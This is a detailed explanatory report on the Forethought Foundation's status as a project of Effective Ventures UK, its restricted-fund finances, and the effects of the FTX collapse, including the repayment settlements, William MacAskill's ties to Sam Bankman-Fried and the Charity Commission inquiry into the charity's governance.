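# The Forethought Foundation: its funding, Effective Ventures and the FTX aftermath

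## What the Forethought Foundation was and who was legally responsible for it

The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research was an Oxford organisation that funded and publicised research on how to do the most good with limited resources. The philosopher William MacAskill founded it in 2018, and it closed in 2024. MacAskill is one of the originators of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how best to help others. The foundation was a project of a larger charity, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), or EV UK, which was legally responsible for it. It was never a charity or company itself. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. EV UK had received money from FTX's philanthropic arm, and two of EV UK's trustees had ties to that arm. A year later the trustees decided to move all the charity's projects into new organisations.

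Global priorities research is the study of which uses of money and effort would do the most good, with particular attention to the distant future, as Open Philanthropy described it when it recommended a grant to the foundation. (Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was EV UK's largest funder.) Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is among the most important moral aims people can have today. The foundation was particularly interested in the stronger claim that this should be an altruist's main goal, and at its launch it wanted research criticising the idea as well as defending it.

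Most of that research was to come from students. The foundation's Global Priorities Fellowship offered master's and doctoral students, at first in philosophy and economics, £5,000 a year and the chance to apply for full funding of their degrees. The foundation worked closely with the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and paid the stipends for the institute's own student fellowship. The Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* lists 37 members in the 2022 cohort. Some worked on the foundation's central questions, such as population ethics or how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous value. Others worked on subjects far from those questions, including the management of earthquake and tsunami risk and the philosophy of psychiatry.

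The foundation also promoted ideas to the public. In 2022 it focused mainly on MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*, which argues for longtermism to general readers. Its stated objectives for the year to June 2022 included finishing, publishing and marketing the book, and marketing was the foundation's largest expense.

### How a charity houses a project

MacAskill had meant to turn the foundation into an independent charity in 2019, but that did not happen. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* still described it as "primarily a project of EV UK", with the affiliated American charity, EV US, supporting particular initiatives. EV US paid for part of the book's marketing, for instance.

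This arrangement is called fiscal sponsorship. A charity takes in a project and lets it use the charity's legal status and tax reliefs, so the founders can start raising money without registering anything. In exchange, they usually pay a fee and give up some autonomy.

The Forethought Foundation did not exist in law, so it could not sign contracts. A donor who wanted to pay for a new researcher there made the agreement with EV UK, which held the money in a restricted fund, meaning that the charity could spend it only on the purpose for which the donor gave it. The foundation's director chose the research and, within an agreed budget, the researcher, but EV UK was the employer. When EV Ops, the operations team that served all the projects, announced its new name in September 2022, a reader asked who actually worked for Effective Ventures and was told that everyone on every project was technically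 an employee of one of the two charities. The operations team ran payroll, visas, accounting and compliance, according to Effective Ventures' *Who we are*. If the researcher later had a grievance, or the donor wanted the money back, the claim was against EV UK. If the project overspent, the charity had to cover the shortfall, as EV UK did for the foundation in the summer of 2022.

In *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF* (January 2023) and the discussion beneath it, the boards of Effective Ventures explained how responsibility was divided. A project's leader was responsible for its programme, strategy and tactics. The board was responsible for a problem anywhere in the charity, including choosing the wrong leader or failing to supervise a good one. Until November 2022, neither charity had a chief executive, and project leaders reported directly to the trustees. EV UK appointed its first chief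 executive, Howie Lempel, on 16 November 2022, five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Effective Ventures had no formal scheme setting out which powers the board had delegated, and to whom, until early 2023, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023*.

People in the movement disagreed about how independent that left a project in practice, including in December 2022 in the comments on a post by Jeff Kaufman (2022), *CEA Disambiguation*. One commenter held that there was really a single organisation, since one board made the decisions, and that a complaint about any project was a complaint about the charity. Kaufman replied that project leaders were independent more in the way a chief executive is than a department head, so it made little sense to blame one project's staff for what another had done. Other readers thought it depended on who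 could dismiss a project's leader, and the trustees had that power.

Kaufman's description fits the ordinary running of the foundation, where the trustees had no obvious reason to pick fellows or edit book chapters, but it fits a crisis much less well. After FTX failed, the boards took a direct part in daily operations and coordinated all the projects' legal, financial and communications strategies, because the legal and financial problems belonged to the charities. The trustees had delegated freedom to project leaders and could withdraw it. One reader of the January 2023 post also pointed out that trouble in any project affected the others. Someone on the Effective Ventures side, giving a personal view, agreed that pooling projects probably made them more cautious and left open whether that was good.

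### Two charities and a shared name

Much of the confusion over who was responsible comes from the name Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which people used for both an umbrella organisation and a team within it. By Kaufman's account, two Oxford groups, the giving pledge Giving What We Can and the careers service 80,000 Hours, wanted to incorporate in 2011 and created CEA as an umbrella for both. The company was formed on 23 February 2012 and registered as a charity in England and Wales on 20 November 2012, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). The umbrella then developed its own team, also called CEA, which ran conferences, supported local groups and managed an online forum.

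On 17 August 2022 the charity changed its name from Centre for Effective Altruism to Effective Ventures Foundation, and on 10 February 2023 it added "(UK)". The community team kept the old name and continued as one project among many. Hardly anyone outside noticed at first, since the operations team mentioned the change only in passing in its September post, and the boards later conceded that the announcement had been unclear. The EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* entry describes the foundation as "part of the Centre for Effective Altruism", which is accurate only if the name means the charity, because the foundation did not belong to the community team.

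EV US also changed its name, from Centre for Effective Altruism USA to Effective Ventures Foundation USA. There were two charities because donors can generally get tax relief only by giving to a charity in their own country. A British taxpayer who wants Gift Aid, for example, has to give to a British charity. Most of the larger projects belonged to both charities jointly, but the trustees described the Forethought Foundation as "primarily" EV UK's, which puts the main responsibility for it with the British board.

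The British board also controlled the American charity from 1 July 2021, when EV UK became the sole member of EV US (a member of a non-profit company has powers somewhat like a shareholder's). EV UK gave up that position on 7 December 2022, less than four weeks after the FTX filing, so it was the American charity's parent throughout the months when FTX money was arriving. The change also makes the accounts hard to compare, because those for the year to June 2022 combine the two charities, while those for the following year cover only EV UK. The auditors qualified their opinion on the later accounts because EV UK should have included the American charity's figures up to 7 December.

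### The trustees

Six people sat on EV UK's board in the year to June 2022. Lincoln Quirk is also listed in that year's accounts, but he did not join until May 2023, before the auditors signed off the accounts.

| Trustee | Time on the board | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | Throughout the year | Founder of the Forethought Foundation; unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund |
| Toby Ord | Until 29 July 2022 | Oxford philosopher; author of *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk |
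| Claire Zabel | From 2019 | Staff member at Open Philanthropy, where she was a program director by 2023 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Until 11 February 2023 | Led EV UK's purchase of Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford |
| Nick Beckstead | From 1 July 2021 | Chief executive of the FTX Foundation |
| Tasha McCauley | From 1 July 2021 | Board member of the AI company OpenAI |

The existing trustees chose new ones by vote. If one trustee opposed a resolution, the board usually postponed it for further discussion. The six unpaid trustees supervised eight main projects and several smaller ones across the two charities, in a year when the group had an average of 92 staff.

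MacAskill had started the foundation and been its first director, and he also sat on the board to which its director reported. The board therefore had to judge a project that one of its own members had created. EV UK, the charity he helped to govern, was also spending heavily to promote his book *What We Owe The Future*. It disclosed his books as related-party transactions and recorded £119,614 in royalties from *What We Owe The Future* in the year to June 2023. No trustee took pay from the charity in the year to June 2022.

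Two other trustees worked for organisations that gave EV UK money. In the accounts to June 2023, Effective Ventures disclosed that Zabel was a program director at Open Philanthropy and had "significant influence over some of the funding decisions" affecting several of the charity's projects. She had been on the board since 2019, according to *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*. Effective Ventures did not mention her in the matching note in the previous year's accounts. It disclosed that one trustee was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and stated that there were no further related-party transactions. Yet EV UK received £38.3 million in grants from Open Philanthropy that year, about 26 times what it received from the FTX Foundation.

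Beckstead was the FTX Foundation's chief executive, though neither the accounts nor the Charity Commission identified him as such. The Commission counted two trustees with FTX connections, one as the foundation's chief executive and the other as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, its grant-making arm. In January 2023 the boards named Beckstead and MacAskill as the two who had stood aside from all decisions about FTX since early November. Beckstead was by then also on the board of EV US, so his withdrawal left both charities with one fewer trustee to decide the most serious question they faced.

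### The fall of FTX and the recovery of donations

Sam Bankman-Fried, an American entrepreneur who supported effective altruism, founded FTX in 2019. Customers used it to buy, sell and store cryptocurrency. In early November 2022, doubts spread about the finances of Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them. FTX Trading and many affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy in the United States on 11 November. Prosecutors later showed that Alameda had been using billions of dollars of customers' money, and on 2 November 2023 a jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. A judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

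A charity that had accepted FTX money in good faith could still face demands to return it. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, its administrators collect its assets and divide them among its creditors. They can also try to reverse certain payments made before the filing, so that a failing company cannot give its assets away and leave its creditors with nothing. Federal law covers payments made up to two years before the filing, and state laws often reach back further.

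The administrators can seek to recover a payment on either of two grounds. For the first, they must show that the company paid with intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, whatever the recipient's state of mind. For the second, they must show that the company was insolvent when it paid and did not get "reasonably equivalent value" in return, but they don't have to show bad intent by anyone. A supplier who delivered a thousand pounds' worth of computers for a thousand pounds is safe from a claim on the second ground. A charity is in a weak position, because a donor gets nothing of comparable worth in return.

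Good faith does not protect the charity either, because the statutory defence covers a recipient only up to the value it gave in exchange, which for a gift is normally zero. Congress added some protection for charitable donations in 1998, but only for gifts from individuals, not companies. An English charity might have disputed the American court's reach, since American judges have disagreed about how far these powers extend to payments abroad, but the case would have been expensive and the result uncertain.

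EV UK's FTX money dated from 2022, well inside the two years. In the accounts to June 2022, which the auditors signed in August 2023, the trustees warned that the bankruptcy might lead to claims against both charities, but they could not yet estimate the amount or timing. The FTX estate would have to bring any claim against the charities, because they were the legal recipients. It could not sue the Forethought Foundation, which had no legal existence apart from the charity that held its money and employed its staff.

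## Who paid for the foundation, and how the FTX money was returned

EV UK held the foundation's money in a restricted fund. The charity's annual accounts showed how much the fund had received, how much the foundation had spent and how much remained, but usually not who had given the money.

The table below shows the fund for each year to 30 June, in pounds. The year to June 2022 has two rows because Effective Ventures reported it twice, first with EV US included and then, a year later, for EV UK alone. Differences of £1 come from rounding in the accounts.

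| Year to June | Charities covered | At start | Income | Spending | Transfers | At end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | EV UK | 1,538,923 | 1,552 | 625,011 | −146,090 | 769,374 |
| 2022 | EV UK and EV US | 769,374 | 1,103,053 | 3,949,494 | 0 | −2,077,067 |
| 2022 | EV UK | 769,374 | 1,094,295 | 1,964,411 | 0 | −100,742 |
| 2023 | EV UK | −100,741 | 1,542,469 | 1,733,458 | +1,316,240 | 1,024,511 |
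| 2024 | EV UK | 1,024,511 | −147,720 | 599,532 | 0 | 277,259 |
| 2025 | EV UK | 277,259 | 256,786 | 380,550 | 0 | 153,495 |

According to the combined figures for 2022, the foundation began the year with £769,374, received £1,103,053 and spent £3,949,494. This left its fund £2,077,067 in deficit, the largest deficit of any restricted fund in the two charities. The charities had to cover the shortfall from their other money.

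The foundation had spent £625,011 the year before. Effective Ventures attributed £1,660,504 of the new total to marketing, which accounts for roughly half the increase. The foundation was preparing *What We Owe The Future* for publication that year. It also gave £851,806 in grants, up from £258,080, and spent £506,220 on direct salary costs. Part of the increase comes from a change in coverage, since the 2021 figures leave out EV US, but EV UK's own spending on the foundation still tripled.

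Royalties recovered little of the marketing money. EV UK earned £119,614 from the book in its first year and £47,221 in the next, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024*. The trustees judged the book by how well it spread the ideas of effective altruism and longtermism, since it was never meant to make a profit. They reported that it had sold well and expected its effects to last, as those of MacAskill's earlier book had.

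### The deficit and the unnamed grant

Most of the 2022 deficit was in the American charity, EV US, which spent £1,985,083 on the foundation and received £8,758 for it, leaving a deficit of £1,976,325. EV UK's share was £100,742.

The trustees said in the 2022 accounts that the foundation had since received a grant and was no longer in deficit. The grant was agreed after the year ended, so the charity could not count it as income for that year. Effective Ventures did not name the donor, who remains unknown.

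Two transfers in the year to June 2023 suggest where the money went, but not who gave it. CEA transferred £1,316,240 to the foundation inside EV UK, with the donor's permission, and the foundation transferred the same amount to CEA inside EV US. This left the foundation's total funds unchanged but gave it more money in Britain. Effective Ventures said this lengthened the foundation's "UK runway", the time it could keep operating there before its money ran out. Without the exchange, the British fund would have ended the year £291,729 in deficit instead of £1,024,511 in credit.

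The foundation had started nearly £2 million short in America, so it would have needed about £3.3 million in new American money to give up £1.3 million there without being in deficit. That estimate ignores exchange rates and any further spending by EV US. It suggests, but doesn't prove, that most of the unnamed grant went to EV US. If so, the British accounts for 2023 understate what donors gave the foundation that year, possibly by a lot.

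By the year to June 2024, spending had fallen to £599,532, slightly less than in 2021. The 2024 income figure is negative, probably because EV UK deducted the foundation's charges for central services from its income. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* states that the charity recorded such charges as reductions in a project's income. If it did the same in 2024, the foundation's central charges exceeded its new donations.

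The last row of the table covers the new Forethought, which kept using the fund under the old name until it left EV UK on 28 February 2025.

### The donors with names

The foundation itself received two known grants. In January 2019 the EA Infrastructure Fund gave it $64,000. That fund belongs to EA Funds, which was another Effective Ventures project, so the money came from donors who had let the fund's managers choose the recipients.

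The larger grant came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended £278,488 (about $348,993), reportedly in April 2023, as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. If the date is right, the grant provided about 18 per cent of the foundation's income in EV UK for the year to June 2023. It came late enough to be the grant the trustees meant when they said the deficit had gone, but was far too small to clear £2 million by itself.

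These two grants account for little of the foundation's funding. It already held £1.5 million in July 2020, and EV UK alone recorded another £2.6 million of income for it over the next three years. The donors of the rest are unnamed. They may include Open Philanthropy again, or the FTX Future Fund, but the accounts don't show whether they do, because Effective Ventures did not break down either funder's gifts by project.

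Open Philanthropy's support for the charity as a whole was on a different scale:

| Year to June | Open Philanthropy grants to EV UK | EV UK's total income | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £38,285,688 | £55,694,454 | 69% |
| 2023 | £39,037,949 | £61,955,574 | 63% |
| 2024 | £14,393,034 | £31,663,819 | 45% |
| 2025 | £7,076,993 | £12,083,820 | 59% |

Very little of this was for the foundation. Its £278,488 was under 1 per cent of what Open Philanthropy gave EV UK in the year to June 2023. Some of the money did not stay with the charity at all: at the end of that year Effective Ventures owed Open Philanthropy £3,352,129 in grants to be returned, the same amount that had passed through a fund for a shared office in London. (The figure is very close to the £3,340,021 that EV UK paid the FTX estate, but the two have nothing to do with each other.)

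Open Philanthropy also gave Effective Ventures general support, which a charity can spend as it sees fit. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation* reproduces the funder's description of two such grants, totalling $11,425,000 and dated December 2022, the month after FTX failed. The grants were not made to the Forethought Foundation, but they may have helped it indirectly, for example by paying for central staff that Effective Ventures' projects would otherwise have had to fund. Effective Ventures did not publish how it used the money.

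### What FTX gave, and what the charities returned

EV UK recorded donations from the FTX Foundation of £1,478,708 in the year to June 2022 and £2,766,546 in the following year. The second amount must have arrived in the few months before the bankruptcy. FTX provided under 3 per cent of the British charity's income in the first year and under 5 per cent in the second. The American charity received much more from FTX.

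After FTX collapsed, EV UK put the money it had received from FTX into a separate fund, so that its projects could not spend it. The fund took in £3,580,291. In November 2023 the charity agreed to pay the FTX estate $4,246,503, or £3,340,021, and the estate gave up all possible claims against it. The payment came from the separate fund, which had £240,270 left. None of the payment came from the Forethought Foundation's fund.

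EV US reached its own settlement the same month. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported on 14 November that FTX had asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve the return of more than $22.5 million. Effective Ventures later announced that the two charities had together paid $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

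Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, questioned these figures in *Habryka's quick takes*. He had read in the Charity Commission's report that "the charity" returned $4,246,503.16, and he thought this seemed to conflict directly with the $26.8 million that Effective Ventures had announced. He suggested that EV US had received most of the money and the Commission had looked only at EV UK, and someone confirmed this in a reply.

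The arithmetic supports that answer. Subtracting the British payment from the total leaves $22.54 million, the same figure that a commenter who had read the court filing had already given for EV US's 2022 receipts. The filing predates the Commission's report by months. The regulator and Effective Ventures were both right because they were describing different things.

Another discrepancy, which Habryka did not raise, is harder to explain. EV UK's recorded FTX donations for the two years add up to £4,245,254, about £905,000 more than it repaid. At the exchange rate implied by the settlement, they would be worth roughly $5.4 million, which doesn't fit the claim that the charities returned everything they received in 2022. The total in pounds is within 1,250 of the settlement in dollars, so somebody may have mixed up the currencies when preparing the 2023 accounts. Effective Ventures did not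 explain the difference in the accounts. The amount repaid is well established, since both the charity and the regulator reported it, but the amount received is less certain.

### Why EV US repaid all of the 2022 money

EV US had also received about $2.7 million from FTX-related sources in 2018 and 2019. The estate dropped its claim to those payments and got back all of the 2022 money. The commenter under Habryka's post who had read the filing thought this was the most likely bargain, because EV US probably had no workable defence for the 2022 payments and the older ones would have been harder for the estate to recover. Most of the older money dated from 2018, more than four years before the bankruptcy, and it was less clear that Alameda had been insolvent then.

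The same commenter considered two other motives. EV US might have expected to save money by fighting the claim but decided that the bad publicity would outweigh the savings, or it might have wanted the settlement's protection against having to hand over evidence. The commenter thought the second very unlikely, because the agreement expressly kept the estate's right to demand evidence from EV UK, which probably had most of the same information. Neither charity explained its reasons in detail, so the commenter's account is informed guesswork, but it fits the weak legal position of a charity holding recent donations from an insolvent company.

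It is less clear whose money EV US used. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the payment. In its reply, Effective Ventures neither confirmed nor denied this. It promised that new donations would not go towards the settlement and that no project would have to contribute more. It also said that, except for money from FTX, it would not use donations already made to specific projects.

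When it announced the settlements, Effective Ventures said that all the money had either come from FTX or been allocated to the settlement "with the knowledge and support of their original donor". So at least one other donor seems to have paid part of the settlements. Open Philanthropy is an obvious candidate, given its size and its general grants of December 2022, but this has not been publicly confirmed.

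### How exposed the foundation was

FTX had intended most of its money for other projects. According to the commenter's summary of the filing, the donations that EV US returned were mainly for CEA and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Another $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students, and about $750,000 each was for the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can. The Forethought Foundation is not on the list. The summary does not cover EV UK's smaller settlement, so the foundation could still have received some FTX money in Britain.

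The British accounts make a large dependence on FTX unlikely. In the accounts to June 2023, Effective Ventures described three projects that the collapse had left short of money:

- The Atlas Fellowship had spent money in Britain while its FTX funding was in America. When EV US froze what remained, EV UK had to cover a deficit of £1,403,659 from its unrestricted funds.
- Project Solve, which worked with young people, had no other source of funding and shut down. EV UK covered its deficit of £137,524.
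- Lakeside, a residential property in Oxford, never received the FTX money that the charity had expected for it. EV UK put it up for sale with its fund £133,627 in deficit.

So the collapse cost EV UK over £1.5 million in unrestricted money for Atlas and Project Solve, even though the settlement came out of frozen FTX donations. The foundation was not one of the projects in trouble, and had more than £1 million in its British fund on the same date. That balance depended on the exchange with CEA, but the exchange moved money the foundation already had and did not cover a loss caused by FTX. The foundation's large deficit of June 2022 also came before the bankruptcy.

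The foundation bore some of the cost of the crisis through its central charges. EV UK's support costs included £1,943,792 in professional fees in the year to June 2023, compared with £366,670 for both charities together the year before. The fees stayed high in the year to June 2024, at £1,740,584, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), and fell to £513,515 the year after.

Not all of the extra expense was because of FTX. The charity was also dealing with a separate investigation into a former trustee's conduct and, from late 2023, preparing to break itself up. It passed the cost of its core operations on to its projects, whether or not they had ever received money from FTX, and did not publish how much of the extra expense the foundation paid.

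## MacAskill's ties to Bankman-Fried and the Charity Commission inquiry

FTX's money went mostly to other projects, but MacAskill, who created the foundation, had close ties to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. He introduced Bankman-Fried to effective altruism, advised the fund that gave away Bankman-Fried's money and recommended him to other people. There is no public evidence that MacAskill knew about the fraud. The case that he misjudged Bankman-Fried is much stronger, and he has accepted it.

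MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, over lunch before giving a careers talk in Boston. MacAskill dated the meeting to 2012 in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?* (2024). TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) put it in 2013 and credited MacAskill with convincing him to take a well-paid job in finance and give the money away, known as earning to give. MacAskill described a smaller role for himself, recalling that Bankman-Fried had already joined online discussions of earning to give and was also considering politics and journalism. When they met again six months later, Bankman-Fried had an internship at the trading firm Jane Street. MacAskill probably helped him decide on a path he was already considering.

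In the autumn of 2017 Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA. They planned to give half the profits to the movement's causes. Bankman-Fried sat on the board of the American charity now called EV US until 2019.

### The Future Fund and the messages to Musk

MacAskill got back in touch with Bankman-Fried in early 2021, when FTX's success became public, to find out whether he still intended to give his fortune away. By the end of that year Bankman-Fried had put Nick Beckstead in charge of the FTX Foundation and was planning to give about $100 million over the next year. MacAskill began advising Beckstead in January 2022, part-time and unpaid. He told Clearer Thinking that he worked mainly on strategy, such as how to divide money between AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and on hiring. He also pushed for the name Future Fund, because he did not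 want the philanthropy tied to a cryptocurrency company.

The fund gave away more than $160 million in under nine months. TIME counted about $33 million for organisations connected to MacAskill: $17.9 million for Longview Philanthropy, $13.9 million for CEA and $1.2 million for the Global Priorities Institute. The Forethought Foundation was not on the list, though he was more closely connected to it than to any of the others. Its absence is further evidence that the foundation didn't depend on FTX, unless the CEA figure included money for other projects in the same charity.

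On 29 March 2022 MacAskill texted Elon Musk, who later bought Twitter, that Bankman-Fried had been interested in buying the company himself, and suggested talking about a "joint effort", as Fortune (2022) reported when a lawsuit made the messages public. A second Fortune (2022) article put Bankman-Fried's possible contribution at between $3 billion and $8 billion. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022) reports that Bankman-Fried backed off after a phone call with Musk.

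A critic later asked why anyone would think buying Twitter was the best charitable use of several billion dollars. MacAskill replied in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) that Bankman-Fried had seen it as an investment that would leave him with more to give away. MacAskill said he had only wanted to introduce Bankman-Fried to Musk. He was in contact with Musk, he said, because Musk had pledged at least half his wealth to charity and it mattered a great deal where that money went. This explains the introduction, but MacAskill also gave Bankman-Fried a glowing reference when Musk asked for one, although Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had described him as reckless.

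MacAskill also praised Bankman-Fried in public. He cited him on podcasts as someone planning to give away 99 per cent of his wealth, and wrote approvingly that Bankman-Fried drove a Corolla, though MacAskill had visited the expensive resort where FTX's staff lived. In August 2022 MacAskill invited guests to a dinner in New York for *What We Owe The Future*, and the invitation named "my friend, Sam Bankman-Fried" as host.

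The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter, they said they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to pay grants they had promised (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). They also condemned any deception or dishonesty by FTX's leaders. Beckstead and MacAskill both signed the letter.

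### The warnings about Bankman-Fried

In April 2018, within months of Alameda's founding, four executives met Bankman-Fried in the firm's Berkeley office, offered to buy him out and threatened to leave if he refused. They had prepared a document, which TIME obtained, accusing him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. He refused, so they left, along with about half of the 30 staff.

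Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy before and after that meeting. TIME's sources said at least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. They told him and Beckstead that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, had refused to adopt standard business practices and had lied during his first months in charge. One senior figure complained in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the worries as "rumor". Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call. MacAskill later said he had asked the person concerned, who remembered a heated conversation but did not think he had meant to intimidate anyone. MacAskill himself recalled that the conversation was about a different subject.

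None of TIME's sources said they had warned about specific crimes, and none had foreseen a fraud on that scale. Bankman-Fried did not start FTX until the spring of 2019, so they could hardly have warned about its treatment of customers. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, a former employee who worked at Alameda for three months in early 2018 tried to state the charge more precisely. In this version, the charge is that the people who left knew enough about Bankman-Fried's character to predict that something bad would happen, and the leaders they told did too little about it.

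MacAskill and CEA may not have had the expertise to weigh the red flags, as Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) noted, and it was ultimately for journalists, regulators and the police to investigate the allegations. This is a reasonable defence against the criticism that a philosopher should have uncovered the fraud. It is a weaker defence of the decision to advise and vouch for Bankman-Fried, because being wary of someone whose own managers called him a liar doesn't require accounting expertise.

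### MacAskill's own account

MacAskill said almost nothing in public about this until April 2024. *Personal reflections on FTX* says he heard about the split at Alameda only afterwards, mostly from people who had left or reduced their investment. They described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management and inclined to double down rather than accept a lower return. MacAskill concluded that Alameda was a folly and would fail. He asked the investor most closely involved whether Bankman-Fried should leave the American charity's board, and the investor saw no need. Bankman-Fried agreed to step down in mid-2019, after a CEA employee pointed out, among other things, that the charity now employed former Alameda staff who were unhappy with him.

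MacAskill recalled complaints about how Bankman-Fried ran a business, whereas TIME's sources said they had complained about Bankman-Fried's honesty. One reader asked MacAskill to explain the discrepancy. Several people who had left Alameda or cut their investment checked his account and told him it was accurate, but he did not name them. They may not have been the people who gave the sharper warnings.

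MacAskill wrote that by 2022 the early critics seemed to have been wrong. Alameda had prospered, and leading investment firms had put money into FTX. Some of the people who had quit were trading on the exchange, and one had most of his savings there. Others had advised the Future Fund or taken its grants. A reader objected that the behavior of those who had quit was worthless as evidence, since staying on good terms with FTX meant staying close to its money. The objection is strong for people who took grants or jobs, but much weaker for the one who kept his savings on the exchange, because he stood to lose them.

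In November 2021, another commenter estimated that FTX had a 10 per cent chance each year of losing customers' funds, through hacking or bad investments rather than fraud. The commenter cut the estimate to 5 per cent in March 2022 and later lost some savings in the bankruptcy. The commenter had also told someone about FTX's reckless spending and other risks, but later found that the listener had forgotten most of it.

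MacAskill could think of only a couple of odd signs from 2022 itself. The strangest came that September, when he heard in the Bahamas that FTX was raising money in the Middle East. He asked Nishad Singh, a friend and the company's head of engineering, whether anything was wrong with FTX. Singh said no, and MacAskill accepted the answer. Singh later pleaded guilty to fraud.

He was much harder on himself about his judgement of character. He had found Bankman-Fried arrogant and difficult to disagree with, yet had admired him, and wrote that he hated "how badly I misjudged him". He thought he had been too quick to trust people because they belonged to the movement. He also regretted being a trustee, an adviser to the Future Fund and the movement's best-known advocate at the same time, and wished he had left EV UK's board as early as 2017 or 2018.

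### The Mintz investigation

MacAskill stayed silent partly because of an investigation by the law firm Mintz, which Effective Ventures commissioned in December 2022. He had a blog post ready by March 2023, but Mintz objected that his public statements could influence other witnesses. He recalled the firm saying that it might consider resigning if he published. Effective Ventures also restricted what staff and trustees could say about FTX, on the advice of its lawyers.

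Mintz finished in September 2023, after dozens of interviews and a review of tens of thousands of messages and documents. It found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including employees, project leaders and trustees, had known about the fraud. The finding covers both MacAskill and Beckstead. Effective Ventures announced the result in December but did not publish the report. It did not want to expose people who had spoken in confidence or give up its legal privilege, the right to keep communications with its lawyers out of court.

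The finding carries some weight, because a conspiracy would probably have left traces in that many messages. The criminal case also supports it. As one reader of MacAskill's post observed, several FTX insiders were cooperating with prosecutors and had good reason to name anyone else involved. But outsiders cannot check whom Mintz interviewed, which records it saw or how hard it pressed the witnesses, and its client was the organisation under investigation. Finding no evidence of knowledge also does not settle what people suspected or whether they handled the warnings sensibly. Effective Ventures acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern.

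Some people in the movement wanted a second, public investigation. Zachary Robinson, then chief executive of EV US, opposed it. He expected that witnesses would talk only if the investigator kept their evidence confidential, and that a report without such evidence would not restore trust. Mintz's investigation and related work had already cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. One critic of this general approach replied that the more the movement protested its innocence without convincing evidence, the guiltier it would look to outsiders.

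### The Charity Commission's inquiry

EV UK filed a serious incident report with the Charity Commission on 19 November 2022, eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. English charities have to file such a report when something threatens significant harm to their money, reputation or beneficiaries. EV UK said that it held £3.3 million and a further $300,000 from FTX and related bodies, and that two trustees had FTX connections. On 2 December the trustees added that they had excluded those two, Beckstead and MacAskill, from all discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy.

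The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December and announced it the following month. It could demand documents and answers and, in a serious case, appoint a manager to run the charity or replace its trustees. It said at the start that there was no indication of wrongdoing. One reader skimmed ten published reports on other charities and found that four had closed and four more had lost or gained trustees through the regulator's intervention. Many of those cases had begun with obvious misconduct, so they were a poor guide to this one.

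The Commission examined whether the trustees had protected the charity's property and how they had governed the charity, including their relationships with funders. It published its report on 22 May 2024.

The Commission concluded that the trustees "acted diligently and quickly" after FTX collapsed by setting the FTX money aside and taking independent legal advice. The trustees also asked the National Crime Agency for a defence against money laundering, which lets someone deal with money they suspect is criminal without committing an offence. The Commission played no part in the settlement with the FTX estate and learned of it only after the charity had agreed to it.

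It was more critical of how the trustees had run the charity before then:

- The governing document had rules on conflicts of interest, but nobody had given trustees or staff formal training or guidance on how to recognise or report one.
- New trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022.
- The charity had financial policies, but staff did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.
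- It was unclear at any given time whether the two trustees connected to FTX were acting for EV UK or for the FTX Foundation.

The Charity Commission's (2024) press release said the charity lacked a formal process for declaring conflicts of interest, but reported no evidence of mismanagement. The Commission also found no evidence of an unmanaged conflict over the FTX Foundation's money, or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests. It had used its legal powers several times to get information from the trustees and third parties, so its findings didn't rest only on the charity's own assurance. However, a charity that doesn't require its trustees to declare conflicts will also have fewer records of them.

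The missing disclosure rule might not have helped much. Beckstead joined the board in July 2021, several months before he took charge of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill had been a trustee for about a decade before he began advising the Future Fund. A form filled in on joining would not have shown either role. EV UK needed trustees to update their declarations as their outside work changed.

The Commission also looked at a safeguarding report about another former trustee, which had nothing to do with FTX, and advised the charity to strengthen its policies further.

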